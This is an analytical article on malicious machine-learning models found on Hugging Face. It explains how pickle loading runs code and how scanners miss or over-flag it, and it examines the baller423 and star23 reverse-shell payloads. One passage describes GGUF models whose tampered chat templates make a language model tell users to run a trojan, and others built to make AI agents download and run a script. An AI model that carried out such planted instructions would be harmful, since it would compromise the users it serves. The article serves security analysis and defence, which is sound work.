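# JFrog's 2024 discovery of about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face

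## Why loading a model file can run code

In February 2024 the software company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing machine-learning models. One of them gave a remote machine control of any computer that loaded it. David Cohen, a senior security researcher at JFrog, described the findings in a company post, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*.

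Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, a public site where anyone can upload or download models. The Hub held 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to the paper *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Training a model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often use one that somebody else has trained, either as it is or adapted to their own task.

JFrog sells tools for securing software supply chains, meaning the outside code and files that a company builds into its own products. Its post ends by promoting one of these tools, which sits between a company and the Hub and blocks downloads of models on JFrog's list of malicious ones. JFrog therefore had a commercial interest in the problem it described, which is a reason to look at how it reached each finding but doesn't make the findings wrong.

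The attack relies on a documented feature of a format many people use to save their models, so it doesn't need a software bug.

### What a model file holds

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. A model file stores the weights and sometimes also instructions for rebuilding the model around them. PyTorch, the leading library for developing models, writes an archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive normally contains a folder of files holding the raw numbers, and a file named data.pkl that records which part of the model each block of numbers belongs to and the block's shape.

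The danger lies in data.pkl, not in the raw numbers, which can do nothing by themselves. data.pkl uses pickle, Python's built-in storage format, which programmers like because it can save almost any Python object and restore it later with a single command. Restoring objects from a stored file is called deserialization, and with pickle it amounts to running a small program.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a page of the Hub's documentation, includes a short example of such a program, made by pickling one sentence of text. The program has five instructions, which the loader carries out in order. The first gives the version of the format, and the second gives the length of what follows. The third supplies the sentence, the fourth saves it in case a later instruction needs it again, and the fifth stops the program. The loader also keeps a stack, a pile of values on which each new value goes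 on top. When it reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top value as the loaded object.

Those five instructions can't do harm, but pickle also has instructions that import and call functions. To import a function, the loader reads its name from the file, fetches the function from the Python software on the user's machine, and puts it on the stack. To call a function, the loader takes it and its arguments (the values it works on) off the stack, runs it, and puts the result back. Legitimate model files need both kinds of instruction because the loader has to call functions to rebuild the model's arrays of numbers.

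By default, the pickle loader imports any function named in the file. The Python Software Foundation's official manual page, *pickle*, opens with a warning that the module "is not secure" and that users should unpickle only data they trust. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of pickle models on the Hub, traces public warnings about untrusted pickles back to 2011.

### What `__reduce__` is for

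Some objects can't be restored from a plain copy of their contents. Kellas and colleagues give the example of an object whose weights are in a separate file, which Python has to read again to restore the object. A programmer can arrange this with a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. In the example, the function reads weights from a file, and the argument is the file's name. When somebody saves the object, pickle calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and the arguments into the pickle. When somebody loads the pickle, Python calls that function with those arguments to recreate the object.

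The first two items that a `__reduce__` method returns are a callable, such as a function, and its arguments. Python requires the first item to be callable, but does not check that the call builds an object or has anything to do with the model. Whoever writes the method therefore chooses the function and its arguments, and every machine that loads the file in the default way makes the call. The victim does not need a copy of the attacker's class, because the file contains only the function's name and the arguments.

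Pickle stores functions by name and leaves out their code, so an attacker cannot put a new function into the file and has to name one that the victim's machine already has. Hugging Face explains that this limit gives little protection, because Python has built-in functions that run a piece of text as code. An attacker can name one of these functions in the pickle and supply the text, which becomes the payload, the hidden code that runs when the file loads.

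### A harmless demonstration

The same documentation page shows the whole sequence with a payload that only prints a message. The example starts with an ordinary pickle of the sentence "my friend needs to know this". It then uses Fickling, which Trail of Bits' *Fickling* page describes as able to analyse and rewrite pickle files, to insert extra instructions before the sentence. Loading the file with the normal Python command and printing the result displays "you've been pwned !" and, below it, the sentence.

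The loader runs the inserted instructions first. It imports the built-in function that runs text as code, reads a one-line print command as the argument, and calls the function, which prints the message. The call leaves an empty value on the stack. The loader then follows the original instructions, puts the sentence on top of the empty value, and stops. Because it returns only the top of the stack, the user receives exactly the data the friend meant to send.

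A successful load is no evidence that a file is safe. A model can load without errors and work normally even though a malicious payload ran during loading. The payload has the same access as the program that loads the file, including any files and passwords that program can read. In the case that gave JFrog's post its title, a model from a user named baller423 carried a payload that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to a remote one that could then send it commands.

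In early 2024, PyTorch's normal loading command, `torch.load`, used Python's unrestricted pickle loader by default, so it did not block code in a model file from running. JFrog notes that users of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using models, commonly loaded PyTorch files with the same command.

### Safetensors and Keras

Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes its deliberately simple design. A file begins with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes each array of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a loader has nothing to execute. But the file holds only weights, so the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else, usually a library the user has already installed.

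Kellas and colleagues found that uploaders who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version as well, for programs that still use it.

Formats other than pickle can also carry code. Keras, a library for building models on top of Google's TensorFlow, offers a component called a Lambda layer, which can contain any Python function and is saved with the model. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), a public security notice, warned in April that an attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute it. Keras 2.13 and later block models with Lambda layers by default, but only if the file uses the newest Keras format. The check does not cover the two older formats, H5 and SavedModel, which were the Keras formats that JFrog was scanning.

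Google disagreed that this was a vulnerability. It said TensorFlow's documentation already told users that models are in effect programs, and that running an untrusted one is like running untrusted code. The CERT Coordination Center published anyway. It doubted that the many newcomers who download models from community sites understood this, and thought they might reasonably expect a model only to compute predictions. Users' assumptions about pickle differ from its documentation in the same way.

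In 2024, the risk of loading a Keras model depended on the software used to load it. Transformers accepts TensorFlow weights but not complete TensorFlow models, so it never loads a Lambda layer. JFrog warned that loading the same model directly with Keras would run the Lambda layer's code. Hugging Face's documentation recommends TensorFlow weights as a safe substitute for pickle, while JFrog counts Keras models among the dangerous ones, because the documentation is about weights alone and JFrog was looking at whole models.

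### What the Hub's scans checked in early 2024

Hugging Face was scanning for malicious files when JFrog published its findings. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page states that a scan starts each time a user commits a change to a repository, the folder where an uploader keeps a model's files. Two of the scans looked for harmful code.

Hugging Face's first scan used ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that catches many known kinds of dangerous file. Hugging Face says ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, so a second scan checked for those. It reads a pickle's instructions without running them and lists every function the file would import. The Hub shows this list next to the file and highlights any import that looks suspicious.

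It uses PickleScan, an open-source program that compares a file's imports with lists of safe and dangerous functions. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the program's download page, gives a sample result for "totally-harmless-model", a test model on the Hub. The scan found one infected file and one dangerous import, a built-in function that evaluates text as code.

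A list of suspicious function names can miss a dangerous function that nobody has added to it, or flag one that a model needs for legitimate reasons. Kellas and colleagues describe a false alarm over a language model that recognises names in English text and has over a million downloads. The Hub's scanner marked some of the model's imports as suspicious. The researchers concluded that the model was safe after examining its operations and the source code of the library that produced it, which is more work than most users would do before loading a file.

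*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such false positives occur. PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 safe models, or about 25%. The paper also reports the Hub's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories: 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. If about a third of these files carry a caution, users will probably learn to ignore it.

Hugging Face warns in its documentation that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. Users remain responsible for judging whether a file is safe, and the company advises them to load models only from people and organisations they trust. Uploaders can also sign their files cryptographically, which proves where a file came from but not that it is harmless. Hugging Face continued to allow pickle files, and when the scan correctly flagged one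 as unsafe, users saw a warning but could still download it.

### What has changed since

PyTorch made the largest change. Since 2022 its loading command had offered an option, `weights_only`, that replaces the ordinary pickle loader with a restricted one, but users had to turn it on themselves. The restricted loader imports nothing while it reads a file and can call only functions on a short approved list, roughly those it needs to rebuild arrays of numbers. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki called the old default "inherently unsafe" and announced that the option would become the default, first in test builds and then for everyone. PyTorch (2025) released version 2.6, with the new default, on 29 January 2025, about eleven months after JFrog's post. A file that relies on importing an unapproved function now fails to load, with an error, unless the user or the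 program overrides the setting.

Many programs override the restriction. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered their models only as pickles, and found that 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the restricted loader rejects. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models keep working, and the user may never find out. PyTorch's error message includes instructions for turning it off, with advice to do so only for files from a trusted source.

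The restricted loader has also been vulnerable. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that before PyTorch 2.10.0 a specially made file could corrupt memory and potentially run code even with `weights_only` on. PyTorch's *torch.load* page lists the safer setting as the default but still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

Pickle has declined more slowly than its reputation suggests. Hugging Face described safetensors in April 2026 as the default format for distributing models on the Hub. But when Kellas and colleagues surveyed repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025, 44.9% contained a pickle model and 21% had only pickle models. Repositories with pickle models drew over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but that figure overstates the exposure because about 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories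 that also held a safetensors version, which users may have used instead. Pickle-only repositories accounted for more than 400 million.

Qin and colleagues more recently found a much lower rate of pickle use: 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covered popular repositories of any age and the later one only new ones. Together, they suggest that most people who publish a model today choose another format, while many older pickles stay in use. Some big publishers still release new pickle files. The most popular one among the new repositories came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

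## How JFrog scanned the Hub and counted about 100 models

JFrog built its own scanner to search the Hub. The scanner ran several times a day over every newly uploaded model and focused on the model files.

JFrog considered PyTorch files by far the most likely to carry malicious code, followed by Keras models in the H5 and SavedModel formats, because many people use these formats and techniques for making them run code were already public. Concentrating on these formats was sensible, but it meant the scanner would find most of its malicious models there, so the count is not evidence that other formats were safe.

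JFrog did not publish a list of the malicious models, the number of models it had scanned, the date it started scanning, or its rules for deciding whether a payload was harmful. Its post names six repositories. JFrog presented two of them as demonstrations, and its own researchers had uploaded a third. The other three came from two accounts, baller423 and star23, whose models carried similar reverse shells. Outsiders could therefore check only a small and unrepresentative part of the count.

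Later documents describe the approach in more detail, although the 2024 scanner may have worked differently. According to *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, a manual page for JFrog's commercial scanner, the scanner first looks for models that execute code while loading. A verification system then analyses that code and decides whether it is malicious. JFrog (2025) explained that the analysis extracts the hidden code, turns it back into readable Python, and examines how the code uses each function. Neither document gives the criteria for the final decision.

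### The count and its breakdown

JFrog counted "around 100" malicious models and showed the breakdown in charts, which news reports described. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* reported that about 95% of the models used PyTorch and 5% used Keras. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that around 50% could hijack objects and around 20% opened a reverse shell. Because the total was about 100, these percentages are also the approximate numbers of models.

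JFrog's description of the formats does not match the 95 to 5 split between PyTorch and Keras models. Cohen wrote that PyTorch models were the most common, "followed closely" by Keras models. He may have meant only that Keras came second.

The categories are harder to interpret. A reverse shell, like the one in the baller423 model, is a specific action, but JFrog did not define "object hijacking". It probably refers to how pickle attacks take over the rebuilding of an object. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) uses a similar term, "object injection", for this weakness. Security Boulevard also mentions arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like. This may account for some of the remaining 30%.

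If that reading is right, the chart mixed methods with effects. Object hijacking describes how a payload starts, and a reverse shell in a pickle file would normally start the same way. About half the models would then be in a category that doesn't show what their code did. Only the 20 or so reverse shells in the published breakdown clearly point to a harmful payload.

### Three meanings of "malicious"

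Cohen wrote that "malicious models" meant only those with "real, harmful payloads", and that the count excluded false positives. Later in the post, he put "malicious" in quotation marks and wrote that most such payloads were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. He described their purposes as "seemingly legitimate".

Two explanations would reconcile these statements. The later one may refer to a larger group of suspicious models, from which JFrog picked out the 100 harmful ones. Or JFrog may have counted any payload that could give someone control of a computer, even if a researcher wrote it as a test, in which case most of the 100 could be researchers' work. JFrog did not say which it meant.

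Part of the difficulty is that "malicious" can mean at least three things:

- **The model runs code on loading.** More precisely, it runs code that has nothing to do with rebuilding the model, since ordinary pickles also call functions.
- **The code does harm.** It might steal passwords or open the computer to a stranger.
- **The uploader means to do harm.** This depends on the person's purpose, which the file may not reveal.

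JFrog's post includes a model that runs code when loaded to open the calculator on a Mac, a common way to demonstrate that an attack would work. It does no harm, and the uploader almost certainly meant none, since opening a calculator would gain an attacker nothing and would alert the victim. JFrog captioned the example "unharmful". By JFrog's stated definition, the model should not be among the 100.

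A year later, JFrog judged a similar model differently. MustEr/vgg16_light opens the Windows calculator. JFrog wrote that it had "clear malicious intent" and criticised other scanners for marking it only as suspicious. JFrog argued that the command is harmless but proves the model can run any command, so an attacker could easily substitute a dangerous one.

That is a good reason to block the file, since a company has no use for a model that starts other programs. But it shows only that the model runs code when loaded. The claim about intent is especially odd because JFrog, in its 2024 post, attributes another model from the MustEr account to its own research team. JFrog's manual also uses a MustEr model as its example of a malicious package. If JFrog applied the same standard in 2024, its count would include harmless demonstrations, possibly some of its own.

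### Why scanners flag so many safe models

Most of the Hub's false alarms also occur because a model can run code without doing harm. In March 2025 JFrog analysed all the models that the Hub then marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning, and concluded that more than 96% were false positives.

The 96% applies to the Hub's warnings. JFrog said it had already removed false positives from its own count, so the figure does not mean that only four of its original 100 models were dangerous. But the accuracy of JFrog's count depends heavily on that removal. At the 2025 rate, someone starting from the Hub's warnings would have to examine about 2,500 flagged models to find 100 real threats, and correctly discard the other 2,400.

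JFrog blamed many of the false alarms on one function, `getattr`, which fetches a part of a Python object by name. It gave the example of a test file named to indicate that the model is benign and that any detection is a false positive. The file uses `getattr` to fetch an image-recognition model's `forward` routine, which neural networks use to compute their output, so the call is ordinary. A malicious file could use `getattr` to fetch a function that runs system commands, and a scanner that checks only for the name `getattr` would flag both files.

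Academic researchers had already found the same pattern. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues searched the Hub for malicious code and found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle models. They inspected what each call fetched and found no malicious use. The other risky pickle functions in their table, such as those that run text as code, together appeared only 78 times.

The team counted 3,853 uses of risky functions and eventually judged 76 pickle models malicious. If a scanner had raised an alarm for every use, about 2% of the alarms would have been right, which is close to JFrog's figure of under 4%. The comparison is rough because one model can contain several uses.

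When malicious models are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in 5,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches every malicious model but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a collection of 100,000 models, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be wrong. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 25% of safe models, while JFrog's 96% is the share of alarms that were false, so the two figures are compatible.

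JFrog found a similar problem with Keras. It said existing tools marked any model with a Lambda layer as "suspicious" without examining the layer's code. More than 28,000 models on the Hub had that label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. Lambda layers probably explain only a small part of that total, since Zhao and colleagues had found just 72 of them on the Hub the previous July. JFrog also warned that people would ignore such a common label.

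In a press release issued the same day as its analysis, JFrog (2025) also reported 25 "zero-day malicious" models that no other scanner available for the Hub had identified as malicious. "Zero-day" usually describes a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix, but here it seems to mean only that other scanners had not recognised the models. The release does not name the models or explain what they did. JFrog's examples of missed threats included the Windows calculator model, which other tools had marked as suspicious, so some of the 25 may have been less dangerous than the term suggests.

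JFrog published both figures in its announcement that the Hub would show its scanner's results, and it sells products that use the same technology. The 96% figure suggests that competing scanners raise too many alarms, and the 25 models suggest that they also miss threats. JFrog itself decided which models were malicious, so neither figure is an independent test of its scanner. The evidence on `getattr` is good support for the claim that most alarms were false, but the release offers no comparable evidence for the 25 missed models.

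### How other counts compare

Zhao and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to JFrog's search. Their system, MalHug, scanned a copy of the Hub inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, for more than three months. For a PyTorch model, it extracted the pickle file data.pkl from the archive and listed the file's instructions without running them. If any could import or call functions, it converted the pickle into readable code and extracted the suspicious parts. For a Keras model, it recovered the code from Lambda layers.

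MalHug then traced how information moved through the code. Reading a computer's private settings or opening a network connection may be harmless, but a program that sends those settings over the connection is probably stealing them. MalHug also searched for known patterns, such as shell commands that open a remote connection. Researchers reviewed the results by hand to separate attacks from proofs of concept.

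MalHug covered 705,991 model repositories that were accessible in July 2024 and identified 91 malicious models, uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle and 15 (16%) used Keras, about three times Keras's share in JFrog's count. Unlike JFrog, the researchers published the malicious files they found, so others can check their judgments.

The similarity of the two totals is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both searches covered the same site within about five months and probably found many of the same models. Ten of MalHug's 91 came from star23, one of the accounts in JFrog's post, so there were fewer uploaders than models. Zhao and colleagues also list proof of concept among the main kinds of behaviour they found, but say such code posed no direct harm. Their 91, like JFrog's 100, is therefore probably higher than the number of models that would have hurt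 anybody.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reported only 14 models on the Hub that executed a payload, but it found that an attacker could make 10,096 of the 10,528 models it tested (96%) run hidden code. The match with JFrog's 96% is a coincidence.

The most recent count, from the security project Malspark, concerns a different kind of attack. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) described a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, all with models in GGUF, a format people commonly use to run language models on their own computers.

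The total of 3.27 million repositories overstates what Malspark examined. Only 226,310 of them, about 7%, held GGUF files, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan analysed 572,184 chat templates, small programs that arrange a conversation into the text a language model reads. Models in other formats have chat templates too, which probably explains why there were more templates than GGUF repositories. Malspark looked for tampered templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files, and neither check would detect a malicious pickle.

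| Search | What it covered | Malicious models | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, February 2024 | New uploads, mainly PyTorch and Keras; total unpublished | About 100 | 1 in 5,000, if it covered the whole Hub |
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 705,991 repositories, searched for malicious pickle and Keras models | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |

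JFrog's rate is the least certain because it relies on Security Boulevard's figure of more than 500,000 models on the Hub at the time. If JFrog scanned only models uploaded after it started, the true total would be smaller and the rate higher. MalHug's total includes 133,058 repositories without a model, and leaving these out raises its rate to about 1 in 6,300.

Malspark did not count the pickle and Keras attacks that made up the earlier totals, so the much lower rate for 2026 doesn't show that the Hub had become safer. Unlike the calculator example, Malspark's five models do nothing harmful when loaded. Two contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote access, in a part of the file that the loading software ignores. Their templates contained an instruction to begin each answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. The other three were designed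 to make AI agents download and run a script.

A test that looked only for code that runs on loading would miss these models, yet at least two were plainly meant to do harm. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) lists the trojan's capabilities, including stealing saved browser passwords, recording keystrokes and spying through the webcam. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as secure in 2024 because they knew of no way to make it run injected code. The attackers got around this by persuading a person or an AI agent to run the code.

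Malspark also reported download counts, which JFrog had not. The five malicious models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. Düzgün's title describes these downloads as victims, although the article acknowledges that the number of downloads is not the number of people affected. KIberblick points out that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Copies of the two trojan models downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that would prompt a user to start it.

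A one-day scan also misses anything the Hub has already removed. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories on 24 November after JFrog discovered an attempt to steal passwords and keys. Malspark started two days later, so its count could not include them. JFrog's 2024 figure was a running total from repeated scans, so it could include models that were online only briefly, such as the one from baller423.

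## Taking apart the baller423 model and looking for its author

JFrog's scanner flagged goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user named baller423. Both the model and the account were gone from the Hub by the time JFrog published its post, so the main public record of the payload is the code in that post. Similar models from another account, star23, stayed online longer, and other researchers were able to examine them.

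JFrog analyzed the file with Fickling, which can translate a pickle's instructions into equivalent Python without running them. The uploader had apparently used `__reduce__` to insert the payload, a complete Python program of about 40 lines.

### What the payload did

The program began with the address of a remote machine and a port number, which identifies one service on that machine. It then checked whether it was running on Windows.

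On Linux and macOS, the malicious code opened a connection to the remote address, started a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), and attached the shell's input and output to the connection. The shell would then run any commands the remote machine sent and return the results. This happened in a separate thread, so the model could finish loading while the connection stayed open. But the redirection affected the whole Python program, so somebody working in an ordinary terminal might have noticed that the program's own messages had stopped appearing.

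On Windows, the payload used PowerShell, the system's built-in command program, and relayed text between it and the remote machine. It kept trying to connect until it succeeded, then waited for PowerShell to close before letting the model continue loading. A Windows user would therefore have seen the load hang, possibly for hours, so the "silent backdoor" in JFrog's title better describes the Linux and macOS version.

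Opening the connection from the victim's side helps an attacker get past firewalls, which usually block unsolicited incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

JFrog wrote that the payload gave an attacker "full control" of the machine. The shell had the rights of whoever loaded the model, so the attacker had full control only if that person was an administrator. But even an ordinary data scientist's account can typically read training data and unpublished models, and it often holds passwords or access keys for company databases and cloud services. With those keys, an attacker could move from the laptop into those systems, or quietly alter the data used to train later models.

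Nothing in the printed code would reopen the connection after a restart, although *AI Supply Chain Security*, an analysis by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, described the access as persistent. To regain access, the operator would have had to install something more during the session or wait for the victim to load the model again.

### The Korean address

JFrog found that goober2's remote address belonged to KREONET, a high-speed network that serves South Korean universities, research institutes and their industrial partners. JFrog thought this might mean researchers were involved.

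A reverse shell is useful only to someone who controls the machine it connects to, so the address suggests that the author had access to a computer on KREONET. The author could have been a researcher or student with legitimate access, or an intruder who broke into the computer and used it as a relay to hide their own location.

Not everybody on KREONET does research, either. *210.117.225.141 Threat Intelligence and Host Information*, a monitoring page for another machine on the network, reproduces the official registration of the address range that includes goober2's address. Part of that range belongs to the traffic information centre of Gwangmyeong, a city near Seoul. The page also records that the monitored machine, whose address is in the centre's part of the range, attacked database servers in 16 countries. The centre seems unlikely to have done this on purpose.

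A reputation database run by CESNET, the Czech academic network, shows that an address much closer to goober2's was on a blacklist of suspected attackers on most days in mid-July 2026. That was more than two years after JFrog's post, and neither record concerns the machine that goober2 contacted. But the two records suggest that a hijacked computer would not be unusual on the network goober2's address belongs to.

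### The star23 models

Shortly after goober2 disappeared, JFrog found the same payload in other models, including star23/baller13. JFrog said only the address and port differed. The new address led to a data centre, where almost anyone can rent a server. JFrog suggested that the similar model names might mean the two accounts were linked.

The shared payload is some evidence for this. So is the code that Zhao and colleagues printed from star23/baller10, which used the same port as goober2's code but connected to a different address. Still, model files on the Hub are public, so anybody could have copied the payload from one and changed the address.

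The order of events is also unclear. star23 (2023) uploaded baller10 on 13 December 2023, more than two months before JFrog's post, so at least one star23 model was not a replacement for a model JFrog had just exposed. JFrog gave no upload date for goober2. Either account could have copied the other, or one person could have run both.

A stronger link may exist. NSFOCUS analysed nine star23 models and reported extracting four remote addresses. Two belonged to Hetzner, a German hosting company, and one to Sri Lanka's academic network. The fourth was the Korean address from goober2. If a star23 model really contained it, both accounts sent their victims to the same machine, which would be hard to explain unless they had the same owner or one had copied the other's payload unchanged. But NSFOCUS was responding to JFrog's post and may have taken the address from there. Zhao and colleagues, who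 found ten star23 models, mention addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, but none in South Korea.

They suggest that the attackers may have used proxy servers, which relay other people's traffic, to hide their location. If one person ran both accounts, the spread of addresses weakens the case that the author was a Korean researcher. Few people have legitimate access to academic machines in both South Korea and Sri Lanka, but an intruder looking for poorly protected university computers could easily end up with one in each country.

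### "Do not download"

Each model on the Hub can have a card, a page where the uploader describes it. In December 2023, star23 wrote "no download" on the card for baller12 (*Create README.md*, 2023). In January 2024, star23 gave baller13 a card that consisted of the words "do not download" (*Create README.md*, 2024). Zhao and colleagues add that the models carried the label "for research use".

JFrog took the warning on baller13 as another sign that the author was a researcher or AI practitioner. The warning is evidence against the simplest kind of attack, in which the uploader disguises a malicious model as a useful one and waits for people to try it, because such an attacker probably wouldn't tell people to stay away.

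A complaint on the page of baller8, another star23 model, offers a different explanation. In *Ethical issue(s)*, the user samuzaffar99 wrote that the model was "being used to target exposed endpoints", meaning internet servers that download and load models on request. The attacker would give such a server the model's name, and the server would fetch the file and run the payload without anyone at the victim's end needing to read the card. A warning would then help the attacker by keeping away bystanders, who might report the model or fill the attacker's server with useless connections.

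In the complaint, samuzaffar99 doesn't explain how they knew this. The complaint also concerns baller8, while the surviving warnings are on baller12 and baller13. But it shows that the cards are compatible with a real attack, as well as with an authorised security test of such a server, which would look much the same from outside.

### Whether the people who reported baller8 were victims

JFrog wrote that users had reported a dangerous payload in a star23 model, "indicating that they were victims of this model". JFrog's screenshot shows the reports about baller8. Hugging Face later disabled the model, stating in a notice that it contained malicious code.

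A report is evidence that somebody noticed the payload, but not that the payload ran on their machine. NSFOCUS examined nine star23 models and found that the Hub's own pickle scan could flag them, so a visitor could have seen the warning without downloading anything. On 29 February 2024 mcpotato, in *Report*, complained about another star23 model, "death", because it used Python's built-in function for running text as code. mcpotato worked for Hugging Face and was evidently reporting what was in the file.

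*Report* (v2ray, 2023), posted about baller8 on 15 December, reads only "its a virus". Hugging Face's list of discussions for the model shows that the same user had opened an earlier one with an insult as its title. v2ray may have been angry about having loaded the model, or just about finding malware that somebody had left out for others.

samuzaffar99's complaint is better evidence of an attack, because it describes how somebody was using the model. Perhaps samuzaffar99 ran one of the targeted servers and saw the model's name in its records. Even then, the records might show an attempt that failed. One reply asks "you got hit too?", which suggests that its writer knew of a victim or was one. The rest of the discussion is nonsense and a "lol". Hugging Face's activity page for star23 lists this discussion, so star23 probably took part in it, and the question could have been a taunt from the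 uploader. JFrog's inference may be correct, but no public report describes a computer that the payload actually compromised.

### The honeypot

To find out what the operator wanted, JFrog then set up a honeypot on an external server, isolated from any sensitive network. The server held decoy secrets and applications that a data scientist would use. The researchers planned to record every command the operator sent. An attempt to take the passwords, or a note left on the server, would have given them some evidence of the motive.

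The honeypot connected to the remote server, but no commands arrived, and the connection ended abruptly after a day. JFrog did not say which model's address it had used, so the server may have been the KREONET machine or the one in the data centre.

The successful connection shows that something at the address was accepting connections, so the payload was not merely for show. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that the star23 models connected to external servers. The silence has several possible explanations:

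- The operator suspected a trap, perhaps because of the honeypot's network address. The decoys can't have given it away, since the operator never sent a command to look at them.
- The remote machine accepted connections automatically and nobody was watching, either because the operator was busy or because they had abandoned the project.
- The operator was interested only in particular targets and ignored everybody else. This would fit samuzaffar99's complaint.
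- A researcher only wanted to know how many machines loaded the model, although the payload could have counted them by sending one message to a server, with no shell at all.
- The connection reached an unrelated program that happened to use the same port.

The disconnection reveals little about the operator. The operator may have closed the connection, but a restart of the remote machine would also have ended it, and network equipment often drops idle connections. JFrog reported only one quiet session, which isn't enough to tell whether the operator was a careful criminal or a careless researcher.

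### Would it matter if the author was a researcher?

JFrog argued that the author had done wrong in either case. It said a fundamental principle of security research is "refraining from publishing real working exploits or malicious code", and that the author broke it when the code tried to connect to a real address.

A reverse shell proves no more than the harmless calculator model does, but it exposes the user's files to a stranger without consent. The uploader's good intentions don't limit the danger, because the payload had no password or encryption and would have given a shell to whoever controlled the address. If a hosting company later assigned that address to another customer, the new customer could have taken over any machine that loaded the model.

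The best reply starts from JFrog's own examples. JFrog lists contacting a designated server among the harmless things a researcher's payload might do, and that also requires a real address. JFrog's team had itself uploaded a model, MustEr/m3e_biased, that ran code when loaded and that the Hub's scan missed. Taken literally, a ban on publishing working exploits would cover that model too. A researcher could also argue that some tests need a working shell. A company might hire someone to test how far an intruder could get after one of its servers loads a malicious model, and if the server takes its models from the Hub, the tester has to put one there. A tester who wrote "do not download" on the card and sent no commands to strangers' machines might think that was careful enough.

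This reply answers JFrog's wording but not its underlying complaint. Contacting a server is enough to show that the code ran, whereas a reverse shell gives someone control of the machine. One company's permission doesn't cover everyone else who can download a public model, and a warning on the model card doesn't protect people whose programs download models automatically. A careful tester could have made the payload confirm that it was on the agreed machine before connecting, but the printed code contains no such check. JFrog's conclusion therefore holds under the narrower principle that researchers shouldn't publish code that gives somebody control of strangers' computers.

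### A similar name in 2025

On 6 February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported two more malicious models on the Hub. One was glockr1/ballr7, and the other, from the account who-r-u0000, was named with a string of zeros. Each carried a reverse shell whose method depended on the victim's operating system, as goober2's had. The Hub's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe.

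PyTorch's normal loading command could not open the files, so they were poorly suited to attacking ordinary users. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept for a new attack method, though the payload worked.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* pointed out that "ballr7" resembles the names JFrog had found. Its number is also one below that of star23's baller8. ReversingLabs itself drew no connection to baller423, and the resemblance is weak evidence of a common author. Help Net Security judged from screenshots that the models had been online for more than eight months, which would mean they were uploaded in about May 2024 or earlier. News reports had made the "baller" names familiar by that spring, so if the models were uploaded then, an imitator could have chosen the name as a joke.

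The technical evidence doesn't help much. ReversingLabs called the payload "typical", and the address it published matches none of the four in NSFOCUS's list. It gave only that address for both models, so they apparently shared a server, even though the other model's name was nothing like ballr7. Their names would have been a poor guide to whether they belonged together.

Reverse shells have kept appearing in models with no known connection to these accounts. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a model from March 2026 that contained no real weights, only a small pickle file that connected to a rented server in Singapore. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days.

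Nobody appears to have publicly identified the person behind baller423 or star23. Zhao and colleagues, who studied the star23 models most closely, reported only a "possible connection" between the two accounts. Sign-up and login records might show whether the accounts had the same owner, but only Hugging Face would have those records.

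## How the press reported the findings and what Hugging Face did

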